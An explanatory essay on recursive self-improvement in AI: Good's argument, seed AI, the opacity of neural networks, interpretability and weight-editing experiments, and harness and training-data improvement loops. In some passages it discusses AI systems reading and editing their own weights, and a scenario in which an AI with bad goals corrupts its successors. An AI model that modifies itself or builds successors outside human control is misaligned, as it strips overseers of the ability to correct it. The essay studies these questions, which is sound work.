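# Recursive self-improvement in AI: whether it can work, the obstacle of opaque models, and whether catastrophe depends on it

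## What does "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence helps to make more capable artificial intelligence, which then helps more with the next round. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was speculation about machines nobody could build. AI companies now use the phrase to describe their own plans, but people mean different things by it. Some mean a program that understands its own workings and rewrites them. Others mean AI systems that do the job of AI researchers and produce a better model. Disagreements about how fast AI could improve, and how dangerous that would be, often result from this difference in meaning.

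### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it. Set out as numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
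3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could design a better one in its turn, and the gains would not die away.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good skipped step 4, going from step 3 to step 5 with the word "unquestionably". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of the loop, points out that the repetition is implicit in Good's passage: a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, each better than the last at AI research, among other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", notes that many people have since questioned Good's conclusion.

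Half of step 4 is fairly easy to defend. Suppose machine A is the best that people can build. By step 3, A is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to build a better machine, B. Suppose B is the best that A can build. B is a better designer than A, so it should be able to build a better machine still, C. This works as long as no machine in the series is already the best possible and each has the time, money and equipment that its makers had.

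But this reasoning shows only that each machine is better than its maker, not by how much. Good's premises are compatible with both small and large total gains. If the first round raises capability by 10 per cent and each later round raises it by half the previous percentage, the machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. If every round raises capability by 10 per cent, fifty rounds multiply it more than a hundredfold.

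In Good's argument, machines design other machines, and no machine has to read or rewrite itself. He thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but he declined to guess what principles they would use.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky (1999) described something more specific. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, he says he invented the term "seed AI" and explains it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to build new technology such as nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated a single seed AI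 that improves itself to superintelligence as the default scenario.

He later used memory to show what was special about this, which is that the AI improves the system it runs on. Suppose an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, which looks like an ordinary programming problem. The AI itself runs on such an algorithm, so if it finds a better one, it can install it and work on the next problem with a better memory.

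*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, since its growth has accelerated as knowledge made it easier to gain more knowledge, while human brains have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no example of this in nature.

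The same paper is more cautious than its reputation might suggest. Yudkowsky wrote that one round of gains does not necessarily enable another. One of his comparisons was the optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. It can speed up its own code once, but then it has no further optimisations to apply. Yudkowsky also expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures supplied by its programmers, who would do most of the real work. He declined to infer from the history of human culture that a seed AI's progress would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later.

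All of this assumes an AI that can inspect its own workings. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets", meaning networks that cannot inspect themselves, among the comforting assumptions that a careful designer should not rely on. In his view, the designer should plan for an AI that understands its own goals and can change them at will. The field has since built its most capable systems out of neural networks that are opaque in this way.

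### How a modern model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants, consists of a program and a list of billions of numbers called weights. People write the program, which is fairly short and specifies a long series of multiplications and additions. Its overall plan is the model's architecture. The weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. They start out random, and training, not a programmer, sets their values.

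The first and longest stage is pretraining. A training program shows the network a passage of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then scores the network on the token that really came next. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token: close to zero if the network was confident and correct, large if it was confident and wrong. Calculus tells the program how the loss would change if any given weight were slightly higher, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

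new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a network that predicts text very well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning in the process.

Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. For coding and mathematics, an important method is reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. As the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes it, the model writes out steps leading to an answer, and a program checks the answer. If it is right, training makes that kind of writing more likely.

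Nobody has to know at any stage what a particular weight does, because the procedure needs only a score and a direction in which to change the weights.

The last component is the harness, the ordinary software around the finished model. It passes text to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps files. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, so its working memory during a task is mostly the text it is processing. The maximum length of that text is called the context window.

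### Four things an AI could improve

Suppose a model programming a large project notices that it keeps contradicting decisions it made the day before, because the text recording them no longer fits in its context window. It concludes that its working memory is too small. It could try to fix this at four levels, which differ a good deal in how much the model would have to understand.

The harness is the easiest part to change. The model could write a small program that saves every decision to a file and searches the file before each new step. It could also condense older text into a summary, or divide the project among several copies of itself, each with an empty context window. Because the harness is normal software, the model can read all of it, test a change within the hour and benefit immediately. But these changes don't improve the network itself, and the notes will contain only what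 seemed worth writing down at the time.

The model could also add to the training data. It could write thousands of long practice problems whose answers depend on a detail several hundred pages back, along with a program that checks the answers, for use in the next round of training. This requires a way to recognize good memory from a model's answers, but not an understanding of how memory works inside the network. Any improvement appears only after training, in the retrained model. If the problems contain an unintended shortcut, the retrained model may learn the shortcut and remember no better than before.

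Or the model could work on the training code and the architecture. In the standard design, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so a window twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, which is one reason long windows are expensive to run. The model might rewrite the code so that the same chips do the comparisons faster. It might also invent a design that stores older text in compressed form, test it by training a few small networks, and keep whichever version did best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a related exercise that the company gives each Claude model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

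That leaves the weights. Here the model would find the numbers that govern how it stores and retrieves what it reads, work out better values and write them in. Getting at the file need not be hard, since to a computer the weights are numbers like any others. The trouble is knowing which numbers to change and to what, because the weights do not show how the network does what it does. (Training changes the weights too, of course. But there the loss and the calculus find the new values, and nobody has to understand them. Editing weights in the sense meant here is deliberate, like a programmer changing a line of code.)

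A seed AI would have treated its harness, data, training code and weights as a single body of code that it could read from end to end. A present-day system can read the first three as well as any engineer can, but it cannot read the weights in the same way, and they hold most of its ability.

### Two forms of the loop

The four levels fall into two forms of recursive self-improvement. In direct self-modification, a system understands its own workings and rewrites them. In a neural network, the clearest case would be deliberate editing of the weights. In successor-building, AI does the work of AI researchers, using data, code and experiments to produce a new or retrained model. Harness changes fall between the two, because a system that rewrites its own harness is modifying a part of itself that it fully understands, but that part contributes least to its reasoning.

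In 2025, critics objected to the use of "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI automates AI research. They thought the mistake mattered because Yudkowsky's expectation of a very fast takeoff rested on a "seed AI" that could see and change its own algorithm, and so benefit from an idea almost as soon as it had one. An AI that does research on neural networks may know that its own working memory is too small but have no idea how to enlarge it. So it does roughly what human researchers do: it prepares data, adjusts settings, builds training exercises and waits to see whether the scores go up. The feedback is slower, and the system that improves may be a different one altogether. The critics concluded that claims about seed AI do not simply carry over to automated research, though they still expected automated research to speed up AI development a great deal.

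One reply called the original idea "introspective" and automated research "extrospective". An introspective system observes and alters its own thought while it is thinking. An extrospective system reads papers, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results to improve another system, which may be its own next version. The difference matters for safety because research done with code and experiments leaves records that people can inspect, while changes that a mind makes to itself from the inside might leave very little to inspect. The distinction could blur, since an AI trained to analyse the internals of neural networks might be used to analyse its own internals.

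The distinction is sound and the labels are useful, but there is no special reason to reserve the term for the narrow definition. Good's original argument was about machines that build other machines. The definition in LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, is about "making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements" and does not mention source code.

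Ord, by contrast, deliberately defines the term very broadly. His definition covers cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which AI does all of it. It includes both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. It also covers every outcome, from explosive gains to gains that only speed up progress by some factor or soon fade. The advantage is that people can agree that the loop exists before investigating how strong it is.

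Anthropic's definition is narrow in a different respect. The company reserves the term for an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. People must no longer be involved in the work, but the system can use any method and need not understand its own weights. Anthropic says that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. It describes three possible futures: the trend stalls; AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results; or AI systems build their successors themselves. Only the third is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, while the second would also qualify under Ord's definition.

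Recursive self-improvement has already begun under Ord's definition, since AI contributes to AI research, but not under Anthropic's. No seed AI exists.

Salvaggio raises a related difficulty about the word "self". Every automated loop needs a source of feedback on whether a change was an improvement. If people choose the goals and write the tests, then the system that improves itself includes those people. The word is even stranger when a model builds its successor, because the model doing the work stays the same and the improvement occurs across successive models.

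### Three separate claims

Arguments about recursive self-improvement often run together three claims that need separate support.

One claim is that AI can help to make more capable AI, which can then help more. In Ord's broad sense, this requires little. The more demanding versions are that this loop could run without people, and that it could run on networks that nobody understands, not even the networks themselves.

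Another is that the loop would be explosive, meaning that progress would become much faster than before and faster still with each round. Good's argument is missing this step. Whether it holds depends on how large the gain from each round is, how quickly the gains shrink, and how long a round takes, so a real loop could still stall.

The remaining claim is that an AI catastrophe requires the loop. Both believers and sceptics about takeoff sometimes assume this, but it does not follow from either of the other claims. Ord gives reasons to think the loop would add to the danger. For example, it could let a single AI with bad goals corrupt every AI that came after it. This does not settle whether a system that people trained in the ordinary way, and that never improved any AI, could do comparable harm. Salvaggio doubts that AI can drive its own improvement at all. Even if he is right, we would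 still need a separate argument about whether AI that people keep improving is dangerous.

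## Can an AI system read and rewrite its own weights?

The main objection to direct self-modification in today's AI is that nobody can read a neural network, and that this includes the network itself. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The people who build a neural network cannot tell from its weights how it does what it does.
2. The network has no better view of its weights than they have.
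3. Redesigning a system as a programmer redesigns code requires knowing how its parts produce its behaviour.
4. So a neural network cannot redesign itself in that way.

If this conclusion holds, a neural network cannot be the seed AI that Yudkowsky described, but it could still improve in the many ways that don't require understanding its weights. The premises are also less secure than they were a few years ago, because researchers can now explain parts of some networks and models can sometimes report on their own internal states. In November 2026, a group at MIT described a language model that had repaired a smaller one by editing its weights.

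### Why weights are hard to read

The program that trains a large language model can be as short as a few thousand lines. An engineer who wants to change how it saves files can search for the named function that does this and change only that function. The trained network may have a trillion weights, with no names to show what any of them does. Ordinary software also keeps code and data apart, so the routine for looking up a capital city is separate from the list of capitals. In a network, the same weights hold both the facts and the skill of answering, so a change meant for one can disturb the other.

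Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asked which property makes neural networks opaque. He took a model that anyone can follow, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), added one property, and considered whether people could still follow it. They could when he added continuous numbers, since a rule about people above a certain height and age is easy to understand. They could also follow non-linear rules. But nobody can keep track of a tree with a million nested rules. Søgaard concluded that size alone is enough to make a model "inference-opaque", meaning that experts who inspect it cannot say in general why it gives the outputs it does.

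If he is right, how opaque a network is depends partly on who is reading it. A million nested rules are too many for human short-term memory, but a system with a much larger working memory might follow them. So people's inability to read a network does not rule out that an AI someday will.

Another difficulty, besides size, is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so we mostly can't read the network by finding out what each unit does. (A unit, or neuron, holds one of the numbers, called activations, that the network computes on the way from input to output.) The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap.

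A layer with two units can represent three concepts in this way:

- cats = (1, 0)
- taxes = (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adding the results. If a text is only about cats, the activations are (1, 0). The reading is 1 for cats and −0.5 for the other two concepts, which the network sets to zero. If the text is about cats and taxes, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read about 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is normal in text. Real layers are much larger, and two random patterns across 10,000 units typically overlap by only about 1 per cent, so such a layer can hold far more than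 10,000 concepts with little interference.

This makes the network hard to edit by hand. The first unit in the example carries information about cats, taxes and rain, so changing it to improve how the network handles cats also affects how the network handles taxes and rain.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Units that respond to several things can also appear in networks with enough units to give every concept its own.

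### What interpretability research can do

One response to superposition is to look for the patterns instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few of them at a time. Its training minimises:

reconstruction error + λ × (total strength of the patterns used)

λ sets how heavily training penalises using many patterns. Researchers have used this method to extract millions of patterns, called features, from large models. Many features are easier to interpret than single units, and researchers can test an interpretation by turning a feature up or down and watching what the model does.

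Features show what a network represents. To learn how the network uses them, researchers look for circuits, sets of components that together produce some behaviour. They run the model on one input, replace a component's activations with those from another input, and check whether the answer changes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) cites a landmark case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model uses a circuit of 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) to identify who is on the receiving end of an action in a sentence.

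These methods require a lot of computation and explain only part of what a network does. According to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of circuit-tracing tool for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and training one for the largest models is not yet feasible. Explanations can also be incomplete, even for small networks. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team found gaps in that explanation in 2024 and proposed another, and a third team found gaps in both in 2025. If small networks take this much work, a complete explanation of a large model is a long way off.

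Partial understanding is still enough for some kinds of editing. Suppose a company has moved from Paris to Rome and a model needs to learn this. A method called ROME adds noise to the question until the model loses the old answer, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. It treats that layer as the place where the fact is stored and changes the layer's table of weights, W:

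new W = W + (a column of numbers × a row of numbers)

It chooses the column and row so that the company's name now leads to "Rome". Early methods of this kind substantially damaged the model's other abilities, and newer ones do much less damage. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that a deeper problem remains, because interpretability findings usually describe a model's behaviour statistically and so don't show clearly what an edit will do.

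Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without editing its weights. In a method called steering, they record the model's activations on pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour they want and the other showing its opposite. They then add the average difference to the activations while the model runs. This can reduce how much a model flatters its users, but the effect often weakens on tasks unlike the examples.

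Replacing a fact or reducing flattery is useful, but neither makes a model better at learning or reasoning.

AI systems now do some of this work themselves. In the standard set-up, one model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes what the feature represents. A second model uses the proposal to predict the feature's activations on new text, and a close match supports the proposal. Newer agents design their own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared one such agent with human experts on six published circuit analyses, but warned that reproducing published findings is a flawed test. The paper on circuit explainers reports that software increasingly finds the relevant components, but that explaining what they do still largely requires people. Barez and colleagues describe a discouraging result in which agents with tools for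 reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that had only read its transcripts.

### Does a network have a better view of itself?

All of this is analysis from outside, but a network might also have some direct access to its own workings, as people have some access to their thoughts. Asking a network about its workings doesn't test this, because its training text includes a great deal of human introspection that it can imitate.

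Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too. To isolate a pattern for text in capital letters, for example, he recorded the model's activations on such text and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then told a Claude model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when the pattern was added at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable".

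In another experiment he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer. Asked about it afterwards, the model replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, it replied that the word was intended. Apparently the model was checking what it had represented internally before the answer began.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the cause of such detections in models whose weights are public, mainly Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. With the standard prompt, the finished model never reported an injection when there was none. The version that had only been pretrained answered yes about 40 per cent of the time with or without an injection, so it was not detecting anything. In another model, whose developers had published every stage of training, the ability appeared during training on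 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also found part of the mechanism, in which some features respond to the injection and suppress later ones that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

Models may also be able to do more of this than they normally show. Removing the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

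So a network sometimes has a privileged view of itself. But these experiments concern activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing an input, and provide little evidence about weights. A model can notice that it is representing bread without learning anything about how its weights store and retrieve memories, which it would have to know to improve them. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the methods they use for calculation. Barez and colleagues report that models predict their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict another model's. The second premise still looks about right for the purpose of redesign.

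### Repairing a network by editing its weights

The strongest challenge to the opacity objection came in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without the usual training methods. Astra found a fault that made the model repeat itself until it reached its length limit, and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, about 131,000 of 800 million. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Its score on an instruction-following test tripled, although the edit was not intended to affect it. In another experiment, Astra examined the 17,253 weights of a small network without tools and correctly said that the network had learned to play the video game Breakout.

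An AI system located a problem in trained weights, changed them deliberately, and got a large improvement that carried over to another task, which is close to what the opacity objection rules out. But Qwen's documentation already warned about the loops, and a model that never finishes its answers scores badly on almost everything. The edit seems to have let the model use ability it had already gained in training.

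Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, tested how far the method goes. In 16 runs, Astra tried to improve either the same small model or a version with 9 billion weights. In each run it could request up to 50 successful tests on the model, but it could not use the calculus that guides ordinary training. The table gives percentage scores on questions Astra had not used during the search. An asterisk marks an edit that Astra rejected in favour of the original weights.

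| Test | Small model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.35 → 37.80 | 97.70 → 97.35* |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.40 → 58.12 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
| Scientific problems (SciBench) | 1.38 → 18.49 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 25.25 → 29.67 | 80.05 → 81.06* |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.17 → 35.07* | 82.89 → 82.15* |
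| Medical knowledge (MedXpertQA) | 10.57 → 10.81* | 34.57 → 33.46* |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.54 → 3.08 |

The small model improved a great deal on some tests, and the larger one hardly changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room to improve. That explains its result in mathematics, where it already scored 97.7 per cent, but not in medicine or scientific programming, where it had plenty of room. The small model's scores on knowledge tests also hardly changed, as one would expect if the edits remove obstacles but add little knowledge.

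It is also unclear how much Astra understood. In three independent attempts at mathematics it edited the same part of the same layer, which suggests it had found something real. But one attempt changed 1,023 weights and gained 29 percentage points, while another changed over a million and gained only 5. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a successful edit by searching, without understanding the network. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes two follow-up studies that give this some support. In one, an ordinary optimisation method based on Astra's published logs beat Astra's repair and ran the model fewer times. In the other, Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The Breakout result shows that it can sometimes manage more, but Maier (2026),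 in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the MIT experiments vary in strength, with some resting on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers.

To separate reading from searching, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave several models 42 tasks with strict limits on running the network under study. The best scores, out of 1, were 0.93 for identifying properties of networks from their weights and 0.86 for writing small networks from scratch. The best score for repairing networks was only 0.57, on a subset of the tasks, and no agent came close to matching a training-based fix for a language model. The models also had to tell whether a network had never learned a skill or had learned it but was blocked from using it. Claude models scored about 0.49 on this, roughly what guessing would give. An AI trying to improve itself by editing its own weights would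 need this ability to avoid wasting effort on edits that cannot work.

The good scores for writing networks are only weak evidence that a language model could understand a trained one. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined networks that language models had written and found that they were essentially ordinary programs in the form of weights. In the language-task networks it rebuilt from the MIT project, 99 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Trained networks look nothing like this. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that the ability to program a game strategy in ordinary code came before the ability to express it in weights.

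No person or AI is yet known to have understood and edited a network's weights in a way that raised its general capability above what training gave it. The Qwen repair comes closest, but in that experiment and its follow-ups, a large model worked on a much smaller one. A model that edited itself would have to understand something as complicated as itself, and it could not supply knowledge that it lacked.

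### Could AI learn to do it?

One sceptic argued in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced AI might understand its own weights, but too late to matter. To redesign itself, the AI would have to understand an enormous network the way a programmer understands a ten-line script. A system that could do that would be far beyond human ability, and AI would have become dangerous or transformed the world well before then. The sceptic admitted that no rigorous argument establishes this order of events and that it was mostly a matter of intuition.

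The ability seems to be developing gradually, though the intuition is reasonable for complete self-understanding. Astra could repair one fault in a small model without fully understanding how the model worked. If partial understanding is enough for useful edits, a system would not need to be able to read the whole network first. The results on the larger Qwen model are evidence against this, because there was little to gain once the obvious fault was absent.

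A more optimistic reply is that AI systems might learn to predict the effect of a change to a network's weights, just as they learned to predict how a protein folds. They learned this from many known examples, without anyone working out each fold by hand. A system that could predict the effects of weight changes well could compare millions of possible edits and make only the best.

Critics answer that a useful update requires information, which training gets by comparing the network's output with data. A system that proposes changes without that comparison cannot know what it would have learned from the data. If it does make the comparison, it is doing something much like training, which is already very good at extracting this information. Even if a system could predict good edits, the critics doubt that doing so would take less compute than training the model some more.

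The critics seem right about new knowledge. A network can't learn a drug's side effects by examining its own weights if its training data never mentioned the drug. But some improvements need much less information. Choosing one edit from a million candidates takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million. A few dozen test runs can supply that much information, which may be why Astra could fix the loops. Connecting facts that a network already has, or giving it a better way to keep track of a long task, could also require little information. It is an open question how much unused ability such changes could bring out in large models.

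Other researchers are trying something closer to the protein approach. The position paper *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* argues that the millions of existing trained networks are themselves a dataset. It says that systems trained on these networks can generate weights on demand, often matching the results of further training with a small fraction of the computation. This weakens the claim that every change has to come from a new training run. The generator still depends on information from data, because it learns from networks that earlier training produced.

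### Would better interpretability speed up self-modification?

People usually promote interpretability research as a way to make AI safer, for example by revealing deception. But if opacity prevents AI systems from directly modifying themselves, research that removes it could also make such self-modification possible.

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023) develops this worry. The essay was written shortly after OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain units in the older GPT-2, and it imagines an advanced AI that does interpretability research on itself until it can write down the algorithms its network has learned. The AI then replaces parts of the network with ordinary code, which is easier to understand and change, and improves that code without expensive training. Some parts could remain opaque as long as the AI had extracted the ones that matter for its reasoning. The result would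 resemble the seed AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, but it would have started as a neural network. The essay recommends that AI companies never let an AI study its own weights.

The essay states three assumptions behind its scenario: a network's abilities can be turned into algorithms, those algorithms are easier to reason about than the weights, and they run efficiently on available hardware. The author calls the last assumption perhaps the shakiest, because today's chips are already very good at the multiplications that networks use. The first is also doubtful, because much of what a language model knows may be a vast collection of small regularities with no compact description. Translating that knowledge into code would then produce a program as unmanageable as the weights.

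Others who share the worry point out that the work would suit AI. Examining millions of tiny circuits and adjusting each one is repetitive, and easier than making a conceptual breakthrough. A system that can run many copies of itself could do it on a scale no human team could match.

AI has so far advanced through more computing power, better training methods and large numbers of experiments, and hardly at all through people understanding a network's internals and then editing them. This is the usual argument against expecting transparency to improve capability much. Even for the Qwen repair, an ordinary optimisation method could do better. But this record mostly shows what human researchers could do with slow and incomplete tools, so it would be a poor guide if AI agents became much better than people at explaining circuits. The first sign of that might be an edit that improves a large,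 healthy model on tests its editor has never seen.

A ban on self-study would also be hard to define. A model can study an identical copy of itself or a slightly older version, and the tools that find deception are largely the same ones that would guide an edit. Some researchers are trying to build networks that are easier to read, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero. Barez and colleagues note that the systems in use still have conventional designs. If readable designs ever perform as well, developers will have good safety reasons to adopt them, and their AI systems will also find them easier to read.

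## How can AI improve AI without understanding how it works?

The main reply to the opacity objection is that AI can improve AI by proposing a change, testing it, and keeping it if the results are better. Wheat breeders improved their crops in a similar way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They planted seeds, compared the plants and kept seed from the best ones.

Human researchers already improve neural networks largely without understanding how they work. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, describes a routine in which researchers take a system that works, make part of it bigger, fix what breaks and scale up again. Brilliant new ideas, such as the design behind today's language models, are rare. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise attribute most of the past decade's gains in the efficiency of AI training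 to many small changes. So an AI that cannot interpret a network's weights is in much the same position as human researchers.

### The loop, step by step

1. Start with a system and a way to score it.
2. A proposer, which can be a person or an AI, looks at earlier versions and their scores and suggests a change.
3. Make the change and score the new version.
4. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If not, discard it.
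5. Go back to step 2, until the time or money runs out.

None of these steps requires knowing why a change helped. Understanding the system helps at step 2, because better proposals waste fewer tests, but step 4 removes bad guesses either way. The loop also works on things like harness code because, unlike ordinary training, it doesn't need calculus to choose a change.

The loop is recursive if the improved system takes over proposing changes. If it also proposes better changes than the previous proposer, the loop is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. With a fixed proposer, the loop is only weak self-improvement.

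### Improving the harness

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a coding agent, a language model in a harness that lets it read, write and run code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. The Darwin version tests rewrites instead of requiring a proof.

The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own performance on coding tasks, proposed a new feature for its harness and wrote the code for it. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. This rule is more lenient than step 4 above,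 and it helped, because the line leading to the best agent includes two versions that did worse than their parents.

On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were the kind a good engineer might make. The agents learned to view particular lines of a file and replace single passages. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The new harness also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run, raising its SWE-bench score from 19.0 per cent with the original harness to 59.5 per cent.

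But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the rewriting, and its weights never changed. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Clark reports a SWE-bench score of 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, which suggests that better models have since contributed much more than better harnesses.

Later systems tried to fix weaknesses in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One weakness is that an agent that scores well may still produce poor descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Another weakness is that the Darwin Gödel Machine works because coding is both the test and the skill an agent needs to modify itself. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code.

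Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the part that does tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and let the agent edit both. In coding, their system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewing agent. Some of that gain was trivial, since the first agent scored zero only because its answers were not in the required format. More interestingly, the agents gave themselves a lasting memory and began to track which of their earlier changes had worked.

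In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. Over eight days, their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of the agent, tested them on tasks such as training models and improving other harnesses, and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

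The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting. It now kept several strategies going instead of always refining its best solution so far. It also read short summaries of its earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. One further run produced two accepted rewrites, and another produced four.

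### Improving training data and rewards

An AI can improve the weights themselves by producing data for the next round of training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces much of this work to STaR, a method in which a model repeatedly generates solutions and trains on the ones that reach the correct answer.

Self-play goes further by having the model produce the problems too. R-Zero, which uses no problems written by people, starts with two copies of the same model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger learns to set problems at the edge of what the Solver can do, and the Solver learns to solve them, so the problems get harder as the Solver improves. Self-play had earlier produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won. With language models, it works best where a program can check the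 answer, as in coding and formal proofs.

These loops are recursive in a limited sense. The trained model produces the material for the next round of training, but the training algorithm usually stays as people wrote it.

The gains can shrink quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In one, on a system called ECG-RSI, the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent over three rounds. On seven outside tests, the gains from successive rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and results on three of the tests got worse in the last round. Another system, DataFoundry, performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, an early post, had guessed with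 65 per cent confidence that repeated training on self-generated data would bring diminishing returns.

AI agents can also run the training themselves. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small model and has to train it to do well on a particular test. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions of the same small models trained by professional researchers.

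### Improving training code

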